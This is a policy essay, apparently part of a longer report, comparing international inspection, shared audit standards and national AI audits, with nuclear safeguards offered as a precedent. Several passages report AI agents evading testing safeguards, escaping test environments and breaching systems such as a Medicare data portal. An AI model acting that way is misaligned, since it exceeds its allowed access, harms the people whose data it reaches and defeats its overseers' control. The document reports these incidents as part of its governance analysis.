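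The American condition is based on where a model comes from, not how well its home country regulates it. China could reform its regulator and earn an IAIO certificate, and its models could still be unwelcome in those 35 countries, so it would have much less reason to apply. The United States has little need for an international body because it can already impose that body's main sanction without it.

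Trager and colleagues hoped that the first global summit on AI safety, in late 2023, would start work on the IAIO, with agreement on its structure within six months. They noted that 52 governments took about a month in 1944 to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. No government has founded an IAIO. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, suggests that the EU should lead a new body with a narrower purpose. The EU has a large market and enforceable rules, so it could attach real conditions to access to its market, but most of the developers it would need to influence are in the United States and China.

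## The case for shared standards and cooperating supervisors

Countries could instead agree only on how to produce and describe evidence about an AI model, and leave every decision about the model to national law. No international body would inspect companies or certify regulators. If British and Japanese testers used the same method and recorded the same details, each government could use the other's results and still reach its own verdict.

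Shared standards and cooperating supervisors require much less of governments than a treaty does. An inspectorate is of little use without the United States and China, and certification needs a large market behind it, but a common test method is useful as soon as two regulators adopt it. Others can join later, and if one leaves, the rest lose little. Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), in *From principles to practice*, also doubt that a comprehensive agreement on AI is likely soon. Both work at the Bank of Italy, though the paper gives their own views. They think the United States is pursuing a competitive edge, China social control, and the EU human rights and safety. Since legislators are badly placed to align their laws, Borgogno and Perrazzelli want supervisors to align how those laws are applied.

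Shared standards could also remove a lot of duplication. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by Google's charitable arm, cites more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards worldwide. Companies are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. The study recommends "regulatory interoperability", or deliberate overlap between rules, for example when several countries write the same standard into their laws.

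### Same evidence, different decisions

Regulators in countries B and C can reach opposite verdicts on the same model simply because B tests it with the safety filters on and C tests it with them off. If both publish the model version, the filter settings, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, each can see that the other measured something different. B can also learn from C's result what might happen if someone defeated the filters. The two countries can agree on how to report a test without agreeing on policy. B may still allow the model and C may still ban it, because their laws accept different levels of risk.

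### Nutrition labels for AI

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to put this kind of evidence into a standard file that computers can read and compare. They call it an AI nutrition label. Their model is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose technical standards companies use in many countries.

The file would identify the model, its version and the companies responsible for it. It would also cover the model's purpose, training data, performance, known failures, bias, energy use, security weaknesses and human oversight. A final part would match the model to legal categories, such as the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Wasi and colleagues illustrate the format with an imaginary system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. Outsiders could check some of the file's entries by testing the model, but would need company records to check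 others.

| Part of the file | Entry in the example | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support for healthcare triage decisions | Evidence of how hospitals use it |
| Training data | Clinical notes from EU hospitals | The developer's data records |
| Bias | Disparate impact ratio of 0.87 | The model and the test data |
| Energy | 75 tons of carbon dioxide from training | Data centre records |
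| Limitations | Not validated for children | The developer's test records |
| Legal category | High risk under the EU AI Act | Nothing further: each regulator decides for itself |

A disparate impact ratio of 0.87 means that one group of patients received a favourable result 87% as often as another. If B's law requires at least 0.8 and C's requires 0.9, the system passes in B but fails in C, and the developer needs only one file for both. Countries may also define fairness in incompatible ways. Wasi and colleagues would require the developer to report which definition it used, for which groups and with what result, without choosing between the definitions themselves.

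Because the developer fills in the file, somebody else has to verify it. The developer would first sign it with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later changes the bias score, the fingerprint no longer matches. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that this proves only that nobody has altered the file, not that its contents were true. They would therefore have independent auditors or certified laboratories repeat the tests on the same data.

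An auditor who repeats a test can expose an invented score, but an easy test would produce the same flattering score again, so the auditor also has to judge whether the test data were representative. Wasi and colleagues suggest other safeguards against gaming. Developers would have to explain their choice of measure, certifiers could withdraw a certificate if the system performed worse in use, and outside auditors could make spot checks on the live model through an API.

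Those checks all require access, which a file format cannot provide. The label could supply much of a universal audit interface's procedural layer, but countries would still need a legal right to test the model behind it. Wasi and colleagues also develop detailed measures only for bias, energy use and the origin of data. A regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons from frontier models would need equally precise fields for those tests.

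### Learning from bank supervision

Bank supervisors have long cooperated without a world regulator. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on minimum standards for banks, has no legal power, so its members have to put the standards into their own rules. When a bank operates in several countries, its home supervisor usually leads a "college", a group in which supervisors from those countries share information about the bank's risks while each keeps its own powers.

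A college for an AI developer might work in a similar way. Testers in the developer's home country would examine a new model and send a report in an agreed format to regulators in the countries where the developer sells it. Those regulators could ask for further tests, and each would decide what to allow. The developer would deal with one team of testers, and the model weights would never leave its computers.

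The arrangement would depend heavily on the home country. A bank supervisor can demand to see a bank's books, whereas American and British testers still need an AI developer's consent. The home government may also put its own citizens first when something goes wrong. When Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, the Icelandic government protected deposits at home and left Britain and the Netherlands to compensate their own savers. A home government could hold back a bad test result in the same way, to protect a favored domestic developer.

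Borgogno and Perrazzelli want cooperation among a broader set of authorities, covering finance, data protection, intellectual property, competition and telecommunications. One AI product can concern all of them. For example, if a bank uses a language model to sell loans based on personal data, the financial supervisor may worry about unfair lending, the data protection authority about privacy, and the competition agency about collusion. Regulators in Canada and the United Kingdom already have national forums for such overlaps, and Borgogno and Perrazzelli would extend this cooperation across borders.

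The main argument for shared standards and cooperating supervisors is that regulators have less expertise, computing power and data than the companies they oversee. A company that notices this gap may take bigger risks because it expects no one to intervene. Pooling expertise would narrow the gap, and supervisors could agree in advance how to respond to a crisis that develops too fast for ordinary diplomacy. A second argument is that financial firms depend on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and ready-made models, so trouble at one supplier could affect many firms at once. A supervisor that looks only at its own banks could easily miss this.

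But most of these authorities oversee companies that use AI, not the companies that build frontier models. A financial supervisor can ask a bank how it uses a model but may have no power to examine the model itself.

Financial supervisors have already cooperated on a frontier model without a new treaty. In April 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, was collecting information from its members about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Claims Journal (2026). It planned to share the information more widely so that regulators and central banks could judge the danger of autonomous cyberattacks. However, the FSB was gathering what its members knew rather than testing the model. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, called on governments to support safe model release as a priority, and a Financial Stability Board (2026) press release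 added that the organisation was considering what it could do within its mandate.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada wants a board for AI similar to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The idea came up in June 2026, when leaders of the G7 group of large democracies met the heads of several AI companies. According to OpenAI's Chris Lehane, as reported in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum where countries could set common standards, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the FSB. Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018.

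In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. He said it would evaluate AI models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). It remains open who would carry out the tests and what right of access they would have.

If the Board tested models itself, it would be closer to an international inspectorate than to the FSB. The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions to develop and promote policies, but it leaves its members to carry them out and does not examine banks itself. A Board that did the same for AI could set a common test method and compare the results from national testers. To test unreleased models itself, it would need specialist staff, secure access and either a legal right to enter or the developers' consent.

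Carney and Solomon are the Board's main public advocates, and it is less clear who else supports it. On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a statement at the UN urging governments to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Joining the statement does not necessarily mean that the other 19 support the Board.

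American support seems unlikely for now. At the June meeting, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly wanted the United States to lead any such effort, and Carney reportedly said it could. *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that by early September American officials and technology companies were pressing the G20 not to regulate AI. On the day of the 20-country statement, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The FSB had a much easier start, because the G20's leaders, including the American president, created it together in 2009 after the financial crisis.

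Canada has also been cautious about its own role. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). The Board was still a proposal on 3 December 2026, when Solomon told reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

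### The International Network

Governments already have a modest body for common testing methods, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

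The Network took its present name in December 2025. The name no longer includes "safety" and describes the narrower, more technical job of working out how to measure what AI models can do. Members have run joint tests and agreed on a document about good testing practice.

The Network cannot make a company give access to a model, send inspectors into a country, certify a regulator or punish anyone. It has no access to models itself, so each member tests with whatever access it has in its own country. If the Network recommended a test that needed white-box access, members that depend on developers' consent might be unable to run it. And if two members reached opposite conclusions about a model, no one in the Network could overrule either.

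The Network's lack of power may also be why it survives. The United States can belong to a group that compares test methods while its president rejects international control of AI. But without power, the Network can only improve the evidence governments collect, not make sure they collect any.

### A common standard for auditors

The Network works on evaluations, which are only part of an audit. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, has proposed a standard for the audit as a whole. IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a press release, presents its Global Framework for AI Audits, which a panel of researchers took nine months to prepare. The framework has four main requirements:

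- Auditors must be independent and qualified to judge social and environmental risks as well as technical ones.
- They must have full access to models, data and information about risks.
- Audits must take account of different cultures and conditions, especially in poorer countries.
- Auditors must publish their findings and recommendations.

The panel intends the framework for governments, developers, researchers and civil society groups. A regulator deciding whether to rely on a foreign audit could use it to ask who paid the auditor, what the auditor saw and whether the findings are public, even if the two countries had no formal agreement.

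Full access and full publication may be hard to combine, though. A developer that must give full access to its model will want the auditor to keep its secrets, and a detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers. The panel also wants audits to cover the whole supply chain, starting with rare-earth mining. With a scope that wide, two auditors could follow the framework and produce reports that are hard to compare, because one spent most of its time on mines and the other on the model. The framework would need a much more precise test procedure before B could use C's audit in place of its own.

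### Can voluntary standards bind anyone?

Critics object that careful developers will follow voluntary standards, but the developers that regulators most need to examine can ignore them. Governments can also change their policies. Faveri and colleagues recount how President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the American standards agency to write guidelines for safe AI. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025 and asked departments to undo the actions taken under it.

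Supporters reply that a standard stops being voluntary when a law or a large buyer requires it. Wasi and colleagues cite the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. These lists spread without a treaty after an American executive order and later purchasing rules required suppliers to provide them. Wasi and colleagues want governments to treat AI labels the same way. Laws can require audits as well as documents. Faveri and colleagues give the example of New York City, which forbids employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.

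These examples show that standards can become compulsory, but countries may not all require the same ones. Faveri and colleagues report that about 13 American states had executive orders on government use of AI by January 2025, and that the orders did not define AI consistently. If states within one country use different definitions, buyers in different countries could easily demand different versions of the same label, and developers would face the duplication that the label was meant to remove. To avoid this, laws and contracts would have to cite one common text, and governments would have to keep to it when it was next revised.

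Purchasing rules are also limited because they cover only models that a government buys. They miss models that a developer uses only inside the company, which can also cause harm. A law can go further and require evidence before any sale, but a small country has little leverage over a developer that would rather leave its market than comply. A requirement from the EU or the United States would probably change what developers do everywhere, while the same requirement from Kenya probably would not unless many other countries adopted it too.

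Even a compulsory standard can go out of date. Wasi and colleagues compare their label with ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security that helps companies comply with the EU's data protection law. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because ISO 27001 covers how a company works, while an AI label has to describe how a model behaves. After certification, a model may respond differently to new kinds of question. They propose publishing major versions of the label every few years and adding modules for particular fields in between. Developers release new frontier models several times a year, so most new safety tests would have to come through those modules, and each law would have to specify whether a new module applied automatically or needed fresh approval.

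## The case for keeping AI audits national

A country could also decline any common arrangement and audit AI under its own law, with auditors it chooses and criteria it sets. It might still exchange test results with friendly governments, but it would have no obligation to do so. The United States is the most important supporter of this approach, because many of the companies that a universal interface would open to outside auditors are American.

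People defend national audits on four grounds: accountability to voters, secrecy, the benefits of letting countries try different approaches, and the danger of relying on one system. This section treats them separately because an argument that works against foreign inspectors may not work against a shared test.

### Who answers for the rules

In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in India that AI governance should serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

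Speech is the clearest example. Germany makes Holocaust denial a crime, while the American constitution protects it from most government penalties. China's Interim Measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If a common audit included a test for harmful political answers, a model that refused to discuss a banned subject might pass in China and fail in the United States. A technical body could not settle which verdict was right, and voters could not remove its officials if they tried to.

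Countries also differ over risk and rights. A country with very few doctors might reasonably accept a medical chatbot that makes more mistakes than a country with many doctors would tolerate. Voters in some countries want their police to use facial recognition, while voters in others want it banned.

The argument is much weaker for dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as a chatbot that helps a novice make a biological weapon. It also applies more to judging an AI system than to measuring what it does, so it gives a country good reason to keep the final decision, but not to refuse a common test.

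### Military and commercial secrets

The United States told the UN's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it was integrating AI into its armed forces and that UN efforts to control the technology were "counterproductive".

Armed forces can use adapted versions of commercial models. A foreign official with white-box access to the civilian version could search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, and some of those inputs might also work on the military version. Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their certification scheme, but military and civilian AI are hard to separate when the two versions share most of their weights. Close inspection of any kind could also leak trade secrets.

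Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart of the IAEA is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he says verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible. Developers may keep their most advanced work secret, and the technology often has both military and civilian uses. It also spreads quickly, has a huge number of users and can be part of many other systems. He also considers the Pentagon's attitude a significant factor.

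His objection is strongest against a ban, because inspectors would have to show that nobody anywhere was doing the forbidden work. They can test a model that its developer has declared without any such search. Secrecy is a strong reason to keep a rival state's officials away from a model's internals, but a weak reason to stop them from testing a product that any customer can use, or to withhold a summary of what the home regulator found.

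### Several regulators, several methods

Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model, so it may be useful for countries to try different methods. Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made a similar argument for American federalism in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Governments are already taking different approaches to AI audits. The EU sends companies written questions backed by legal powers, Britain tests models by invitation, and the White House is asking companies to hire their own auditors.

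Regulators that use different audit methods can also catch more faults between them. Suppose three regulators each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their methods are fully independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they all run the same test with the same blind spot, the chance stays at 30%. The real gain would be smaller, because testers read the same research and borrow each other's tests.

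Regulators also have to share their findings, because one that isn't told about the flaw still has a 30% chance of missing it. The argument from experiment is therefore a reason not to require a single method, but it also supports creating a channel for sharing results.

Kratsios holds a related view about domestic regulation. He prefers rules for particular uses and industries, though his reason is that they encourage companies to adopt AI, not that they catch more faults.

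### One system to break or capture

If every regulator relied on the same test, an error in it would lead them all to misjudge the same model. Developers would also have only one test to prepare for. A spy who broke into a shared access point might reach several companies' models at once, but would have to break into separate national systems one at a time.

A state could also try to capture the institution that runs the interface, and American officials worry that China would. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a key policy. CSIS thinks the Chinese Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and gain soft power.

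National regulators are open to capture too. According to PBS News, officials at the American testing centre have been reporting informally to the White House. National audits also wouldn't remove the single point of failure. A few American companies supply much of the world, so if only American auditors can examine a model thoroughly and they miss a flaw, users everywhere are exposed to it. Separate audits spread that risk only when several countries have enough access to examine the same model, and few countries have that access.

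### American and Chinese ideas of sovereignty

The American government has consistently defended national control of AI at the UN. In September 2025 Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that Washington argued countries should keep control of their own AI policies. President Trump took the same position at the General Assembly a year later.

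This still leaves room for some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described continuing talks with allies about responding to certain national security threats. The United States has also stayed in the International Network, where its aims include promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

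Kratsios, speaking for the White House in India, defined "real AI sovereignty" for countries that buy AI from abroad as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of their people (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). An American export programme would help other countries build on American technology and keep sensitive data within their borders. But a country could run an American model on its own soil and still have no right to see the developer's training records or safety tests.

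China also stresses sovereignty but wants an international body. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, calls on suppliers of AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and his government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters.

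The two governments therefore disagree about whether the world needs an AI institution, but both want to keep control of AI at home. Li's proposal would give China a forum for shaping standards and sharing technology with poorer countries. The 2023 initiative does not give foreign officials the right to examine Chinese models, so China's preference for the UN does not mean it would support a universal interface.

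### The White House accord

The American alternative to international oversight is a voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

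Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for at each company. The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates for these layers, and the White House then published the dates. The details are in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (a Reuters report) and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

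| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems | Announce a timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
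| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A company could meet these dates with very little auditing. If it hired an auditor on 31 December and its board committee met on 31 January, the committee would have at most a month of the auditor's work to consider. Brundage and colleagues think even their lowest grade of audit takes a few weeks or months. Neither the four layers nor the December dates specify what access the auditor should have or whether anyone outside the company will see the findings.

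The accord remains entirely voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The White House task force that oversees it, the Super Intelligence Force, has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it would have to rely on other agencies or on public pressure to punish anyone.

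Connor Martin used to help run the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, any agreement the committee makes with a company to reduce those risks must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he writes that the accord falls far short of that standard. Its main sentence only expresses a belief that companies "should" adopt the controls, and the word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly about standards. He also argues that the accord leaves commercial incentives unchanged, so spending on safety still has to compete with spending on making models more capable. The December dates partly address his first criticism, since a company that has not hired an auditor by January will plainly have missed a deadline, but they do not change those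 incentives.

Londono (2026) is more positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, he considers the accord a step forward in many ways but thinks it leaves some questions unanswered. Zuckerberg called it a start, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump gave reporters a practical reason for relying on the companies, saying that the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into" them. But the accord's external auditors will have to do at least some of that, and if private auditors can manage it, complexity alone is not a reason to exclude public auditors.

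The accord is also a poor example of democratic accountability. Congress has not voted on it, and Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. An American who thinks an audit was too lenient has no regulator to complain to and no law to cite. The EU's AI Act, which elected legislators passed, is a much better example of what Kratsios argues for, even though it applies in 27 countries.

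Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a firmer version of self-regulation in July 2026, with an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. American stockbrokers already work under a similar arrangement. Their firms fund FINRA, a regulator that writes rules and disciplines members under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, once led the SEC. He may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

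A US audit body funded by AI companies could define what counts as an audit and penalise companies that failed one. It would need federal oversight, because it would be judging the companies that paid for it. Foreign regulators would gain a single American counterpart but no new right to examine models.

### Governments that want more than national audits

Many governments doubt that national arrangements are enough. The 20 countries that called for an international institution in September cited AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real systems, The Canadian Press reported. They proposed convening states when models cross certain "capability thresholds", which would require at least a common way to measure those thresholds. Otherwise, one country could declare an emergency while another saw nothing unusual. Their statement does not commit any of them to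 open a model to foreign auditors.

The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's midterm elections. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that the EU hopes a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies will make a deal easier. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening in working with Congress but expects it to take time. Her caution is sensible. Trump can veto an audit law, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress also cannot negotiate a treaty on its own.

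Britain's plan is closer to the American position than it may look. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. National auditors could carry out the independent checks, so a government could sign without admitting foreign examiners. Disclosure would require more of the United States, especially if companies had to report incidents to other governments as well as to their own.

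### When the harm begins abroad

National audits work reasonably well when a foreign company sells its model in a large market. Uuk reports that after this year's incidents, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The AI Act also lets the Commission conduct evaluations, impose fines and eventually remove a model from the market, so neither company can easily ignore its questions while it wants European customers.

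But the questions came after the harm. Civil society groups and researchers complain in an open letter, also summarised by Uuk, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. A smaller country would have less leverage to get answers.

Australia's experience is more worrying. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government did not hear about it until September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists OpenAI among the companies whose models reached beyond their test environments. An Australian audit of products on sale could easily miss this kind of danger because it arises inside the company,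 possibly before the model has any Australian customers.

Any regulator can download the weights of a freely available model and examine them as closely as it likes, without asking a foreign government. But it cannot stop a criminal abroad from using the same model against hospitals in the regulator's country. The audit would still be worth doing, since it could show those hospitals which weaknesses to fix first.

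For an unreleased model, the developer's home country is in the best position to find the fault. The accord's external auditors might notice that a test environment was badly sealed before an agent escaped from it, but they would report to the company's board, and nothing in the four layers requires anyone to warn Australia. Brandeis's argument for letting states experiment depended on keeping the risk inside the state that chose it, and AI developers have not always been able to do that.

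The smallest remedy would be a duty to warn other countries quickly. Governments agreed to one for nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. A similar duty for AI would keep every audit national and require no common access point. But the warning would come from a government or company with an obvious reason to play down what had happened, and other countries would need some way to check it for themselves if they doubted it.

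## Would states admit foreign inspectors? What nuclear safeguards show

Almost every country already admits IAEA inspectors to check its nuclear material, under a system called safeguards. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 on-site verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Nuclear safeguards are the best evidence that sovereign states can tolerate outside inspection, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. About half of the states under safeguards have little or no nuclear material to inspect. The United States and China, which lead in AI, accept only light checks because nuclear-weapon states are subject to different rules.

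### From declaration to inspection

The legal basis for nuclear safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The IAEA's model text for these agreements sets out the procedure.

The state first keeps its own accounts. It divides its nuclear plants into "material balance areas", measures what enters and leaves each one, and reports the results to the IAEA, along with design information about the plants. Inspectors then check these accounts with their own measurements.

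Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should end the year with 110 kg. If a physical count finds 109.5 kg, the "material unaccounted for" is 0.5 kg. The IAEA's technical conclusion for each area is this figure and its margin of error.

Inspectors compare the gap with a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb from roughly this amount. If only 0.5 kg of plutonium is missing and the margin of error is small, the store probably did not lose enough for a bomb that year. If 9 kg is missing, inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb, but they cannot conclude that anyone took the plutonium, because some may be stuck in pipes or the scales may be wrong.

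Measurement is harder in a large plant. If a plant processes 2,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5%, the measured total can be off by 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity, even when nothing is missing.

Seals and cameras help fill this gap. Once an inspector has measured a container and sealed it, an intact seal is good evidence that the contents have not changed, and a camera can show whether anyone moved the container. Xinhua reported that the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals.

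During a routine inspection, officials compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count containers, measure some of them at random and take samples for a laboratory. They concentrate on the places where a state could get bomb material fastest. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff estimate how long a state would take to acquire a significant quantity by each possible route. They class routes of two years or less as "near term" and carry out more checks on shorter routes and more sensitive material.

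Nuclear verification is fairly cheap. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots it €171.4 million in 2026, or 39% of the operational regular budget. The same money would pay for more than 100 AI audits at $1 million each, which is the starting price Brundage and colleagues give for their second grade of audit. Checks on chips and data centres would cost extra, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to inspecting a handful of AI developers.

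Getting states to pay is harder. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU complained that €124.2 million of that year's dues, nearly a third, was still unpaid. Members also froze the 2026 budget at the previous year's level, leaving the agency €51 million short of what it had proposed for two years. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that Massimo Aparo, head of the safeguards department, considers its work more financially strained than ever. An AI inspectorate funded by the states it inspects could easily have the same problem.

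### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the state reported it to be, and complete if the state has declared everything. Material accounting is good at testing correctness, but it cannot reveal a plant the state never declared.

Iraq exposed this weakness in 1991. The country was a party to the NPT, and inspectors had regularly visited its declared sites without finding a serious problem. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it close to buildings covered by earlier inspections.

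Inspectors noticed North Korea's deception, as they had not in Iraq, but could not get the access they needed to establish the facts. North Korea made its first declaration in 1992, and samples taken by inspectors suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

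The agency responded with a reform programme, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary describes as an effort to verify that states' declarations are complete as well as correct. In 1997 this led to the model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states may sign. A state with a protocol must report on more of its activities, including uranium mines, and inspectors can visit places it has not declared as nuclear sites.

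The protocol makes a large difference to what the agency can conclude. The IAEA's results for 2024 divide the 190 states under safeguards as follows:

| Conclusion for 2024 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material stayed in peaceful use; the search for hidden material was unfinished | 61 |
| Declared material stayed in peaceful use; the state had no Additional Protocol in force | 31 |
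| No conclusion, because the state used an outdated agreement for small quantities | 15 |
| The particular items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 |
| Material at selected sites stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the rules allow (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 |

The agency therefore gave its strongest assurance for only 75 of 190 states. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that the number was still 75 for 2025, with another 63 states under evaluation. The agency accepts that even its strongest assurance cannot be absolute.

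The same distinction applies to AI. A developer's declaration of three models may be correct but incomplete, if its staff use a fourth.

### Where states keep control

A state has to agree to safeguards before anyone can inspect it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors there check only the items listed in separate agreements. A member's comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state stays in the treaty, and the state may leave with three months' notice.

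Many of the states that accepted safeguards gave up little. In June 2025, 99 states had a small quantities protocol, which simplifies safeguards for countries with minimal or no nuclear material. NPT members also got a promise of cooperation on civilian nuclear energy in return.

States can also refuse individual inspectors. The IAEA needs a state's consent for each one and must propose someone else if the state objects. Repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the agency's board. In September 2023, Iran used this right to bar several experienced inspectors.

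The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought one into force by June 2025. A state that accepts it can still ask for managed access, which lets inspectors into a place while protecting its secrets. The operator might cover a machine, switch off a screen or choose the route through the building. Inspectors must be able to confirm that no undeclared nuclear material is there, and if the restrictions prevent this, the state has to try to satisfy them some other way.

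The older agreements also protect secrets. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on its premises without taking a copy. This resembles the "de facto" white-box access that Casper and colleagues propose for AI models, where examiners work on the company's machines without taking the weights away. Nuclear inspectors have worked under such a rule for decades, which makes it a useful precedent. But a nuclear inspector often needs only to confirm that a room contains no uranium, while an AI examiner may need to study what the company wants to hide.

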